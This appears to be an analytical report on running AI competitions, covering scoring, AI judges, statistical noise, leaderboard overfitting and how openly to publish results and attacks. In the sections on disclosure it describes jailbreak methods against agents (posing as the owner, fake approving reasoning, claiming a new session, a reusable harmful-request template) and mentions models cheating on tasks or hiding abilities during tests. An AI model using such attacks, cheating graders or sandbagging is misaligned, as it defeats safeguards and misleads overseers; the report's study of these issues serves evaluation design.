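Many games rank players with a system like the one used in chess, where players gain points by beating others and lose them by losing. In the usual formula, an agent with rating A facing a red team with rating B has a chance of holding out of

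1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

If an agent and a red team both have a rating of 1,500, the agent has a 50% chance of holding out. If each then improves by the equivalent of 200 points, they remain evenly matched and their ratings stay at 1,500, although the agent would hold out about 76% of the time against last year's red team. The ratings show who is ahead today but not whether the whole field has improved. They can also change when strong or weak entrants leave, even if an agent stays the same.

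ARIA's planned baseline agent and baseline red team could solve this if ARIA does not change them. In this invented example, each figure is the share of sessions without a breach.

| Match | Spring | Summer |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline agent against baseline red team | 70% | 70% |
| Baseline agent against that season's red teams | 60% | 45% |
| Leading agent against baseline red team | 80% | 90% |
| Leading agent against that season's red teams | 70% | 70% |

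The baseline agent did worse against the summer's red teams, so the attackers had probably got better. The leading agent had probably improved too, because it did better against the baseline red team. Someone who saw only the bottom row might think that nothing had changed. The top row is a check on the platform. If that figure had changed, the organisers might have altered something by accident.

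The 2025 organisers built a simpler fixed set of attackers by turning successful attacks into the ART benchmark. They could then test Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest, without inviting 2,000 people back. With one attack per behaviour, models broke the rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model. After ten, most models had failed on nearly all of them. The number of attempts therefore has to stay fixed too, or a newer model could look more secure only because it faced fewer attacks.

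If ARIA's baseline red team were an AI agent, it could adapt to its opponent, unlike these recorded attacks. But it would stay the same only as long as its underlying model did, and a company may update or withdraw a commercial model during a three-year programme. ARIA could build the baseline on an open model and keep its own copy, although this attacker would be weaker than the best available. The baseline would still be useful for comparing seasons, while the prize-seeking red teams tested agents against newer methods.

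### Profit and security

ARIA's plan for a small economy of real organisations makes scoring harder. ARIA invites teams to run "successful organisations" and hopes that secure behaviour will "emerge as winning strategies", but its public description doesn't define success. Profit, the obvious measure, rewards usefulness directly because customers pay for what they want, but it rewards security only when a breach costs the organisation money.

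Some security breaches reduce an organisation's profit, but others may not. If somebody talks an agent into giving away its stock, the loss appears in the organisation's accounts. If the agent discloses a customer's address, the customer suffers and the organisation may lose nothing. Suppose a careful organisation makes £1,000 in a season, while a careless one skips £300 of security checks, makes £1,300 and leaks ten addresses. If ARIA ranks them by profit, the careless organisation will place above the careful one.

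ARIA could fine organisations for leaks. In this example, a fine of more than £30 per leak would put the careful organisation ahead. If the organisers discover only one leak in three, the fine would have to be more than £90. Economists call this charging for an externality, a cost that falls on somebody outside the deal. ARIA's thesis has a similar example, in which a delivery company's agent pays residents for the pollution its vehicle causes.

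A fine is also in effect a weighted sum, since its size determines how much security counts against profit, and it has the same weakness. An organisation that never opens pays no fines and beats every organisation that loses money. This is how the businesses without customers came top in Andon Labs' benchmark. ARIA would need to require a minimum number of sales, or some other evidence that an organisation is trying to trade.

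Rare disasters are harder to include in the score. If the careless organisation also has a 2% chance each season of a breach that costs it £50,000, it loses an average of £1,000 a season, much more than the £300 it saves. But in 98 seasons out of 100 there is no breach, and it finishes ahead. ARIA is right that insecurity makes an agent less useful over a long enough period, but a season is probably too short to show it.

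Paid red teams help here because they can find in a few weeks a weakness that criminals might not exploit for years. But if a red team carries out the £50,000 theft every season, the careless organisation's profit will look far worse than it would in an ordinary market. ARIA could let red teams prove that a theft is possible without taking the money, record the breach under security, and leave the organisation's profit unchanged. It could then plot profit against security, as it first planned to plot utility against security.

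The red teams' rewards also need careful design. If the teams earn a share of what they could have stolen, they will attack the richest organisations and ignore customers' addresses, which have no obvious price. A flat reward for each weakness would draw them to the easiest targets, as in 2025. ARIA could publish a reward for each kind of breach, with a higher one for leaking customers' data than for giving away a discount. It could also pay more when the target is near the top of the rankings.

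## How can an organiser tell whether the scores mean anything?

A system that finishes a challenge five points ahead of another may not be better. The grader could have accepted bad work, the points could have measured something else, or the winner could have been lucky or learnt the test instead of the skill. An organiser has to check for each of these separately, because a fix for one may not help with the others. A longer test, for example, can reduce the effect of luck but won't correct a bad grader.

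### Repairs that passed and were still wrong

Zhang and colleagues compared how well Claude Code and MultiRetrieval, a small agent from Team Atlanta's system, repaired the 63 flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge final. For each flaw, each tool received an input that triggered it and had three runs to repair it. Software then checked whether the repaired program compiled, no longer crashed and passed its functional tests. Two security experts read the repairs that passed.

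| | Claude Code | MultiRetrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the automatic checks | 53 | 57 |
| Wrong, according to the experts | 20 (38%) | 26 (46%) |
| Sound repairs | 33 | 31 |

The automatic checks put MultiRetrieval ahead by four, while the experts put Claude Code ahead by two.

When a program was stuck in an endless loop, the tools often capped how many times the loop could run. One repair to libavif, an image library, stopped the crash but gave the edges of pictures the wrong colours, which the functional tests didn't check. Zhang and colleagues put the share of wrong repairs at 16% for Team Atlanta and 21% for Trail of Bits, but those figures come from the contest's own records and may not count errors in exactly the same way.

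The expert review took about one person-week per tool. The finalists made 202 repairs that counted towards their accuracy, so one person might have read them all in four weeks. That is little work for a $29.5 million competition, though the teams would have had to wait for their results. An organiser with thousands of repairs could read a random sample. If experts found 20 wrong out of 50, the true share would probably be between 26% and 54%. That range is wide, but it is enough to show that the grader needs work.

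### AI judges and appeals

The 2025 red-teaming challenge probably couldn't have handled 1.8 million attempts without an AI judge. Attackers could appeal to human experts, but appeals mostly correct cases where the judge rejected a successful attack, because attackers have no reason to appeal when it accepts a failed one.

When most attempts fail, even a low rate of wrong acceptances can produce many false successes. If the judge had accepted 1% of failed attempts, it would have added more than 17,000 false successes, equal to over a quarter of the 62,000 successes the organisers counted.

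An organiser who knows how often the judge makes mistakes can correct the total. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a share *a* of failed attacks and wrongly rejects a share *b* of successful ones. If it reports a success rate *r*, the true rate is

(r − a) / (1 − a − b)

If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed attacks and wrongly rejects 10% of successful ones, a reported success rate of 3.4% corresponds to a true rate of 2.7%. To estimate the two error rates, human experts must check a random sample of accepted and rejected attacks, including ones that nobody appealed. Feng and colleagues (2026) showed how to allow for a judge's errors when certifying that a failure rate is below a set limit, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

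*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* explains that the red-teaming organisers filtered successful attacks with a stricter AI judge before turning them into the ART benchmark. This second check was sensible, but it means that some attacks that earned points may not have met the benchmark's standard.

### A right answer without a record

A grader can mark every answer correctly without detecting how the entrant reached it. *AI In Cybersecurity Education* (Xi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest at Cyber Security Awareness Week (CSAW), a student-run event, in which teams use language models to solve hacking puzzles. Each puzzle hides a piece of text called a flag, which a team submits to prove that it has solved the puzzle. A computer can check the flag instantly, but the check can't show whether the team's AI found the flag or somebody copied it from a solution online.

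CSAW therefore gives no points for a flag without a traceable record. Teams that work alongside a model submit the whole conversation, and teams with an autonomous agent submit a log of its actions and observations. The organisers check that the flag follows from those steps. If the log gives the right answer without the steps leading to it, the team scores nothing for that puzzle.

The total score also depends on the judges' opinions, and the weights have changed from year to year.

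| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved ("scale" in 2023) | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Creativity | 30% | 30% | 50% |
| Presentation or demonstration | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Speed | 10% | None | None |

In 2025, a team could also earn a bonus of up to 25% for an autonomous or customised system with detailed logs, even if it solved nothing.

Suppose one team gets 100 for puzzles, 40 for creativity and 60 for presentation, and another gets 40, 90 and 80. The first team wins 74 to 63 under the 2024 weights, but the second wins 73 to 62 under the 2025 weights. Rewarding creativity makes sense in a contest meant to teach students, but it makes the total scores a poor measure of whether AI is getting better at hacking. The number of puzzles solved would be a better guide, if the puzzles stayed equally hard.

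Reading logs also takes time. CSAW's main track had 22 valid submissions in 2025, which a few people could read. A larger contest might have an AI read the logs, but a person would then have to check the AI's work.

### Good methods or reliable software?

The AI Cyber Challenge's ranking is weak evidence about which team had the best methods. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the gap between the finalists to stability, meaning whether a system kept working through 143 hours without human help. The organisers released the software projects in seven phases, and several systems had almost stopped scoring by the middle of the contest.

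| Team | Final score | Known failure |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 392.8 | Failed on every project from POI, a Java document library |
| Trail of Bits | 219.4 | Scored little after the third phase |
| Theori | 210.7 | Scored little after the fourth phase |
| Fuzzing Brain | 153.7 | No major breakdown reported |
| Shellphish | 135.9 | Several faults, including a wrongly set language-model budget |
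| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.0 | Lost most of its repair points to a submission bug |
| Lacrosse | 9.6 | Its main scheduling computer ran out of memory and never recovered |

Wireshark, the network analyser, probably caused the trouble at Trail of Bits and Theori. Its 47 test programs took up about 1 terabyte once compiled, which could crash a system that didn't manage its disk space carefully. Zhang and colleagues can't be sure, because teams chose which logs to send to the organisers.

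42-b3yond-6ug earned 70.1 points for proving that flaws existed, more than any team except Team Atlanta, but only 14.2 for repairing them. An organiser can therefore infer very little from its sixth place about how good its repair method was.

Zhang and colleagues also tried simple methods in a laboratory, where each could run without competing for time and memory. Ordinary fuzzing found 34 of the 63 flaws, and the two repair tools fixed 36 between them, including nine that the finalists had failed to repair. When run alone, MultiRetrieval could fix one of those nine, a Wireshark flaw, but inside Team Atlanta's full system, building Wireshark used up most of the 30 minutes allowed for each flaw.

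The researchers conclude that a system that applied these simple methods reliably would have finished in the top three. This is an estimate, because nobody has run such a system through the whole final. Their ties to the winning team may also incline them to value the reliability that helped it win. Still, three of the lower-placed teams have published their own accounts of what broke.

Whether to measure reliability depends on what the funder wants to know. A company that plans to leave a system running for a week should care about reliability a great deal, but a score that includes it could easily mislead a funder deciding which research idea to support next. A system that solves half of its tasks and never crashes scores 50%, while one that crashes after two-fifths of the tasks scores 32% if it solves 80% of those it attempted, even though its method may be much better.

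An organiser could report how long each system was working and how much it solved in that time. Rerunning the code on the tasks that a system missed because of a crash would be better still. Zhang and colleagues recommend that organisers also enter their own baseline systems and collect logs they can use to explain failures.

### One model, two scores

The rules of a test can also change what it measures. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published in September 2026, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information the model works with.

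The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models. The higher score shows what Astra can do with equipment designed for it. If teams can bring their own software, the organiser can rank the combinations of model and software, but shouldn't call the result a ranking of models.

How cheating is scored can matter even more. METR, a research organisation, estimates the length of task that an AI model can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would take. In June 2026, its estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. METR didn't consider the figures robust.

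A score measures how often a model produced a passing result if cheated runs count as successes, and how often it did the task if they count as failures. Organisers usually want the second measure, but they should say so, and define cheating, before the contest. Otherwise they will have to choose between the two scores when they already know which entrant each would favour. Such a rule is more urgent when agents attack the platform to learn how they are scored.

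### Is the lead bigger than luck?

Suppose two systems solve 34 and 31 of the same 63 problems, or 54% and 49%. The lead is 4.8 points. If the organiser wants to claim that the first system is better in general, it has to treat the 63 problems as a sample of all the similar problems it might have set. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for the standard error, which measures how far a score typically strays because of that sampling:

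√(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share solved and n is the number of problems. Each system's standard error is about 6.3 points, so the standard error of the difference between two systems' scores is √(6.3² + 6.3²), or 8.9 points. By convention, a lead should be about twice its standard error before anyone rules out luck. With 63 problems, the winner would need a lead of 17 points, or 11 problems.

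Even that estimate is too optimistic if some of the problems are alike. In the AI Cyber Challenge, five flaws in Shadowsocks were copies of one mistake, so they were hardly independent problems. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. In the extreme case where a system solved either all the flaws in a repository or none of them, the final's 63 flaws would count as only about ten independent ones, and the error on the difference would be over 22 points.

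Published results often leave this out. Messing (2026) found that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*.

#### Comparing the same problems

An organiser can learn more from the same test by comparing systems problem by problem. Of 63 flaws, Claude Code made sound repairs to 33 and MultiRetrieval to 31. Both fixed 28 and both failed on 27, so the comparison depends on the other eight, of which Claude Code fixed five and MultiRetrieval three.

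This paired comparison has a standard error of 4.5 points, against 8.9 if the organiser compares only the totals. The 3.2-point lead is still smaller than the standard error, so it isn't convincing. Eight tosses of a fair coin would split five to three or more unevenly about 73% of the time.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of problems needed, though. An organiser comparing totals would need about 850 problems for a 4.8-point lead to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. A paired comparison would need only about 210 if the systems disagreed as rarely as these two tools did.

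#### Running the test again

AI systems often answer the same question differently from one run to the next, so some of the luck in a score comes from the run. According to *evalci* (2026), two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Averaging several runs reduces this noise but not the luck of which problems the organiser chose, and each extra run helps less than the last. In one of Miller's examples, two runs cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs could cut it by more than two-thirds.

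Averaging and pairing work especially well together. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this for models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in the HumanEval test.

| How the organiser compares two models | Lead needed to rule out luck |
|---|---|
| Totals, one run each | 11 points |
| Totals, averaged over many runs | 8 points |
| Problem by problem, one run each | 8 points |
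| Problem by problem, averaged over many runs | 2 to 4 points |

DARPA ran its scored final only once. The seven teams spent a total of about $356,000 on computing and language models, so three more runs would have cost roughly $1.1 million, less than 4% of the prize money. Those runs would have shown whether a crash was bad luck or happened every time. DARPA paid $1.5 million more for second place than for third on a lead of about 4%, so the reruns might have been worth the money.

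An organiser who can't do more runs can still use a method called the bootstrap to test how stable the ranking is. The organiser draws a new set of problems at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the ranking, then does this thousands of times. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes this check on a particle-physics contest with almost 2,000 participants, and reports that first place was secure but second and third could have swapped. An organiser who finds a tie like that could reasonably split the two prizes equally.

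### Tuning to the leaderboard

In the same physics contest, the team at the top of the public leaderboard finished eighth. It had adjusted its settings semi-automatically to raise its public score, and the improvement didn't carry over to the data that decided the final ranking.

The contest ran on Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions. Entrants typically submit predictions for a test whose answers Kaggle keeps secret. A public leaderboard shows each submission's score on part of the test, and the score on the rest determines the final ranking. Entrants can still infer a little about the answers from each score they see.

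*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how an entrant could raise a leaderboard score without knowing anything about the subject. Suppose the public leaderboard uses 4,000 yes-or-no questions. An entrant submits 1,000 sets of random answers, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote of those sets. The result should score about 61% on the leaderboard but only 50% on new questions.

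Their remedy, the Ladder, shows an entrant a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise the leaderboard repeats the old score. With a margin of one point, it would work like this:

| Submission | Score on the hidden test | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70% |
| 2 | 70.4% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.3% | 71% |
| 4 | 71.9% | 71% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 72% |

Under the Ladder, an entrant never learns that their fourth submission did slightly better than their third, so they can't use small, lucky gains to guide later submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, going from 100 submissions to 10,000 could multiply the error by ten. Blum and Hardt prove that the Ladder's maximum error would grow by only about a quarter.

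They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality, and the ranking hardly changed. This suggests that the method does little harm, but it doesn't show that the method helps in practice, because the contest had little overfitting to begin with. Perhaps more useful to an organiser is their finding that only two of the other nine submissions in the top ten differed significantly from the leader, even with 8,400 photographs in the final test.

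The Ladder has weaknesses too. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if an entrant used ten accounts, the organiser would need about ten times as much test data for the same accuracy. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports severe overfitting when the test is small. The organiser of a challenge with 63 flaws would do better to hide scores until the end.

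#### How common is it?

The early evidence was reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and final rankings in over 100 Kaggle competitions and found little sign of substantial overfitting. Most entrants apparently used the leaderboard to check their ideas rather than to work out the hidden test answers.

Later work gives more reason for caution. *MLE-bench* (2024), which tests AI agents on past Kaggle competitions, ranks them against the private leaderboards because some submissions had overfitted the public ones. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) identifies competitions with large gaps between public and private scores. This is consistent with the earlier finding, since overfitting can be rare overall but serious in a few contests. However, Roelofs and colleagues studied human competitors, and an AI agent can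 make far more submissions than a person would.

Entrants can also gain an advantage by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena (unrelated to ARIA's Arena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It found that a few companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

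If all 27 versions were equally good and each score had a standard error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high. Real versions differ in quality, so choosing the top scorer brings some real improvement, but its score will still tend to be too high.

Singh and colleagues also estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the website, while 83 open-weight models shared less than a third. In their experiment, training a model on more of this data raised its win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in the outcome. They disclose this, and their affiliation doesn't weaken the case against hiding bad scores.

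They recommend that the website publish every score and limit private testing, for example to three versions per company at a time. The organiser of a challenge with a closing date can instead let entrants practise as much as they like, then make each of them nominate one version and score it on problems nobody has seen.

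## How open should the platform be?

In practice, a platform's openness involves at least seven separate decisions, so entrants learn very little from hearing it called "open" or "closed". For example, an organiser can keep its final test secret and publish everything else, or do the reverse.

| What to open | What opening it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | More people and more varied ideas | More weak entries to judge, and entrants nobody has vetted |
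| Platform code | Outsiders can find bugs and reuse the software | Attackers can study it too |
| Scoring code | Entrants can check their scores | Entrants can look for ways to fool the grader |
| Test material | Anyone can repeat the results | Overfitting and contamination |
| Entrants' work during the contest | Teams can improve on one another's ideas | Less reason to enter, and fewer different ideas |
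| Results and transcripts | Researchers can study the failures | Working attacks reach criminals |
| Finished systems | Other people can use and test them | Companies with valuable secrets stay away |

The organiser also chooses when to open each part of the platform. The 2025 red-teaming organisers published the instructions for their stricter AI judge in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, after the contest had ended. Publishing them earlier would have let attackers look for wording that fools the judge, and researchers can still use them afterwards to check its decisions. But entrants need the scoring formula from the start. When DARPA kept part of its formula secret in 2016, some teams guessed that part wrong.

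### What ARIA plans to open

ARIA wants nearly everything in the Arena to become public eventually. Anyone in the world may enter. To make entry realistic for small teams, ARIA's thesis suggests computing credits, hardware kits and a simulated version of the physical environment, usable anywhere. It also suggests a physical site where someone could test an agent for a distant team.

ARIA proposes releasing new code for the platform under the MIT or Apache 2 licence, both of which let anyone use, change or sell the software, but it is willing to negotiate. The company that builds the Arena would keep the proprietary tools it already owned and only give ARIA permission to use them. If one of those tools turned out to be essential, outsiders could read most of the Arena's code but couldn't run their own copy.

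ARIA also wants anyone to be able to export the results, including transcripts "at some point", under a permissive licence. ARIA now plans to have agents sell real products, so transcripts may include what customers said and will need more care. The thesis proposes to forbid biometric inferences, ban uses that could lead to surveillance, and require strict accounting for any data about people.

Entrants can keep their work private while they compete. Afterwards, ARIA will ask all of them to publish it, including model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and training data where relevant, unless that would be unsafe. Since ARIA doesn't plan to host the agents, a team could compete with one system and publish a weaker one. Before every session, ARIA could ask each team for a hash of its code, a short fingerprint that anyone could later check against the published version.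 That would stop a team from choosing afterwards what to publish, but not from secretly running something else during the session.

The default is release after 60 days, with embargoes for vulnerabilities and a public register of incidents. The thesis doesn't specify when the 60 days begin. Suppose a red team finds a weakness on the first day of a 90-day season. If the 60 days begin at discovery, the attack becomes public with a month of the season left, and every other red team can copy it. If they begin when the season ends, the attack stays secret for about five months.

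A team that enters every season also never stops competing, so it might never have to make its agent public. ARIA could avoid this by applying the rule to each version of an agent. The version that competed in spring would become public 60 days after the spring season, while the team went on competing with a newer one.

Open licences are in tension with another of ARIA's aims. British taxpayers fund the programme, and in its thesis ARIA asks how the UK can capture some of the value it creates. Under an open licence, a foreign company could use the tools without paying. The UK might still benefit from having the people who built them, but ARIA lists this among the questions it hasn't resolved.

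### Sharing work during the contest or afterwards

Publishing last season's agents would let every team start from the best one. This could speed up progress, or it could leave everyone working on the same idea.

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) reports a two-week contest that tested this with 733 TopCoder members. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, which was to write a program to compare and label 100,000 genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The researchers ranked participants by skill, then took them three at a time and randomly assigned one to each of three groups, so the groups were about equally skilled.

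Everybody could see the scores in their own group throughout. In the closed group, nobody could see anyone else's code until the end. In the open group, the whole group could see every submission immediately. The mixed group kept its code secret for the first week and shared it in the second.

Each group had $1,000 in prizes per week. In the closed group, the top five shared all of it, with $500 for first place. In the open group, the top five shared half, and the other half went to people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

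| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted something | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Score at the 90th percentile | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Sharing reduced both entry and effort. About 14% of the open group took part, compared with 19% of the closed group. Participants in the open group made an average of three submissions each, compared with seven in the closed group. (The paper gives 3.9 for the open group, but 99 submissions from 33 people is 3 each, which also matches the 56% drop it reports.) Open-group participants said they worked 10 hours each, and closed-group participants said 14. Only 60% of people answered that question, but if they were typical, the open group worked about 330 hours in total and the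 closed group about 650.

The open group still produced by far the best program, with roughly half the work. Thirty of its 33 active members looked at other people's code, an average of 34 times each, and then improved on the leading solutions. The median score was slightly lower than in the closed group, so the gains went mostly to the people near the top.

The open group also tried fewer approaches. Three experts classified every submission by which of ten basic techniques it used, and counted each combination as a separate approach. Boudreau and Lakhani then measured how concentrated the submissions were with

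H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

where each s is the share of submissions that used one approach. H was 0.099 in the closed group and 0.149 in the open group. That is the concentration you would get by spreading submissions evenly over about ten approaches in the closed group and seven in the open one.

Sharing itself may not have narrowed the search. A group that makes a third as many submissions will probably try fewer approaches anyway, and Boudreau and Lakhani accept that they can't entirely rule out this explanation. They point out that people in the open group also tried fewer approaches on average (1.67 each, against 1.96), but those people made fewer submissions too. The concentration figures are better evidence because they compare shares rather than totals.

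Each rule also had only one group. If one exceptional programmer happened to post a good solution early in the open group, everyone there would have benefited, and a second open group might have done much worse. Boudreau and Lakhani warn that the higher scores under sharing may not generalise. They are more confident in the trade-off between effort and reuse, and the mixed group supports that finding slightly, since it fell between the other two on entry, submissions, approaches and best score. But the open group's first prize was half the size of the closed group's, so some of the lost effort may have come from the smaller prize rather than the fear of being copied.

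Innovation Growth Lab concludes that sharing during the work is more useful when an effective solution already exists, and that sharing only at the end suits problems where nobody has one. That seems reasonable, but a single contest is limited evidence for it, especially one where people could improve solutions step by step.

ARIA's plan to keep work closed within a season and open it between seasons resembles the mixed group, but over a period of months. Nobody yet knows what a secure trading agent should look like, so the early seasons need varied designs more than refined ones. If ARIA published the first winner's code straight away, many of the second season's agents might be copies of it, and a single attack could then beat most of the field. Similarly, the 2025 organisers found that attacks often transferred between language models from the same developer. ARIA could hold back the first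 release until two seasons had finished, or reserve some prize money for the best agent built on a different design.

### When should an attack become public?

ARIA argues for openness because "Security by Obscurity creates a dangerously unstable system." Security by obscurity means relying on attackers not knowing how a system works, so a single leak or lucky guess can make it fail suddenly. ARIA prefers "Security by Scrutiny", where many people examine a system and try to break it, its owners fix the flaws these people find, and users trust it because it has survived.

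Publishing an attack is risky because the attack works immediately, while a repair may take months. Some attacks also need almost no skill to reuse. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes a short template in which an attacker only has to replace one phrase with a new harmful request. The template made Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash break its rules on 58% of the behaviours tested. The figure was 33% for a model from Cohere and another from Meta.

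Keeping an attack secret also puts users at risk. If criminals have a 1% chance each day of discovering it themselves, they have a 45% chance of finding it within 60 days, and the people using the agent won't know to be careful. An organiser can reduce this risk by telling the developer at once and warning users about the kind of failure, without publishing the text that causes it.

How long an embargo should last depends on the flaw. If an agent's payment code accepts a forged receipt, a programmer can probably fix it within 60 days. A language model's tendency to obey hidden instructions is much harder to remove, and attacks from the 2025 contest worked even on models that weren't in it. If an embargo lasts until the flaw is fixed, it might never end, and a developer could keep the flaw secret by not fixing it. With a fixed deadline, the attack sometimes becomes public before there is a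 fix. ARIA's thesis allows embargoes but sets no maximum length.

ARIA's argument mainly supports letting many people attack a system. It doesn't require publishing every successful attack word for word. For weaknesses that nobody can yet fix, ARIA could publish the success rate and a general description, and give the full transcripts only to researchers who agree to protect them.

The 2025 organisers took a similar approach. They hid the models' names during the contest but reported results by name afterwards. They described common methods, such as pretending to be the agent's owner, inserting fake reasoning that approves a request, or claiming that a new session has begun, and illustrated them with shortened examples. Their planned private leaderboard was meant to prevent both misuse and overfitting. Their benchmark also left out contest models that weren't yet available to the public.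 Developers could therefore learn about weaknesses in unreleased products before anyone else, which probably makes them more willing to take part.

#### Closed bounties

At the other extreme, an organiser can invite a few people and make them sign a confidentiality agreement. AI laboratories have done this for biology bounties, which pay people to get dangerous biological information out of a model. Secrecy is easy to justify there because a successful entry may contain the information the model was supposed to withhold, and nobody can recall it once it is public.

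But outsiders then have to take the company's word for the result. If it announces that no one broke the model, they can't tell whether 200 experts tried for a month or five people tried for an afternoon. The company could publish the number of participants, the hours they worked, the reward on offer and the number of successes without revealing any attacks. Those figures wouldn't be enough to check the judging, but an independent reviewer who had signed the same agreement could check it.

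#### OpenAI's open-model challenge

In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and offered $500,000 on Kaggle to people who found new weaknesses in them. The weaknesses it was looking for included deceiving people, hiding abilities during tests, misusing tools and scoring well without doing what the task intended (Weedon, 2025, *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*).

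Open weights let entrants run a model on their own computers as often as they like and look inside it. They also make an embargo much less useful. As Weedon points out, OpenAI gave up the ability to enforce safeguards on these models or withdraw access to them. It could release a repaired version, but anyone who wanted the weaker one could keep it.

Weedon has led red-teaming work in the technology industry. She welcomes the challenge but criticises OpenAI for not explaining who decides what counts as evidence, which risks matter most or what would happen to the findings. She also thinks the challenge favoured dramatic hypothetical threats over harms that already occur, such as misinformation, unhealthy attachments to chatbots and models that work worse in some languages.

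The complaint about scope is weaker than the one about follow-up, since no single contest can cover everything and OpenAI could run others. On follow-up, OpenAI asked for "novel" weaknesses, but Weedon found it unclear which ones were already known. An entrant could spend weeks on a problem and then learn that somebody inside the company had found it first. A public list of known weaknesses would prevent this, and with open weights it would give attackers little they couldn't find themselves.

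Weedon wrote while the contest was just beginning, so she couldn't report whether OpenAI acted on the results. She suggests a report on which risks the company chose to address, why, and whether the findings led to real changes. This would take little work to produce. For each accepted finding, the organiser could say whether it had fixed the problem, planned to, or had decided not to.

### Should entrants have to give their systems away?

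DARPA's finalists had to agree to publish their systems before they could accept a prize, and the ARC Prize also makes open-sourcing a condition of its prize money. ARIA asks everyone to publish, including teams that win nothing.

Requiring every entrant to publish could easily put off teams with valuable trade secrets. Suppose a company thinks its secret method is worth £100,000 and that it has a 10% chance of winning £500,000. If only winners have to publish, it expects to win £50,000 and lose £10,000 in trade secrets, so entering is worthwhile. If everyone has to publish, it still expects to win £50,000 but is certain to lose the £100,000, so it stays out and the funder never sees the method.

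However, the losing entries may include good ideas in badly built systems, as some of the AI Cyber Challenge finalists' entries did. ARIA could require only prizewinners to publish, and offer the other teams a fixed sum to do the same. The company in this example would then enter, but if it lost, it would want at least £100,000 to reveal its method, and ARIA could afford to pay only a few teams that much. It would be cheaper to ask losing teams for a written account of their method and what went wrong, without the code.

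Publishing a system may also not be enough to let others repeat its results. The AI Cyber Challenge's finalists relied mainly on models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Anyone can read those teams' code, but running it as they did requires buying access to a commercial model, which its owner may change or withdraw. A team also can't publish weights it doesn't own. If ARIA wants results to be repeatable in five years, it will have to give entrants a reason to use open models, or at least to test their agents with one.

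### What does broad recruitment add?

Most red teams consist of specialists, often employees of the company that made the model, who may share its assumptions about what can go wrong. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues for recruiting the public instead and reviews three exercises from late 2024.

The first was a pilot with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Any US resident over 18 could join online, and 457 people enrolled. They tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant state falsehoods, and a film and television guide reveal how a story ends.

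NIST chose these tasks as safe substitutes for serious problems. *The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) explains that a plot spoiler stands in for privileged information, such as private data or instructions for making something dangerous. In both cases, the system has to discuss a subject while withholding particular facts. A successful attack reveals only the end of a television series, so NIST can share the transcript with little worry.

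This is a clever way to combine open entry with open results, but developers train their models specifically to withhold dangerous information and probably don't train them to protect plot twists. A model that gives away an ending might still refuse to explain how to make a poison. The exercise is therefore better evidence of whether a system can follow a new confidentiality rule than of how well its existing safeguards work.

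NIST's other choices about openness differed from ARIA's. Any team could submit an application if it accepted NIST's data agreement. NIST planned to hide from testers which application they were attacking, give participating teams all the evaluation data, and publish the tools and methods.

The second exercise used the first as a qualifying round. Its organisers picked red teamers from the 30 highest scorers and brought them to a security conference, where they spent three days attacking office software from four companies. A talented unknown could get in, and the companies didn't have to expose their products to all 457 people. A funder with sensitive systems to test could do the same, using harmless tasks in the open round and confidential ones in the final.

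Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority ran the third, which looked for bias across nine countries and languages. Broad recruitment helps most clearly here, because an expert who doesn't speak a language can't recognise an insult or a stereotype in it. Kennedy and colleagues say the exercise produced data for new tests, which Singapore's government is now developing.

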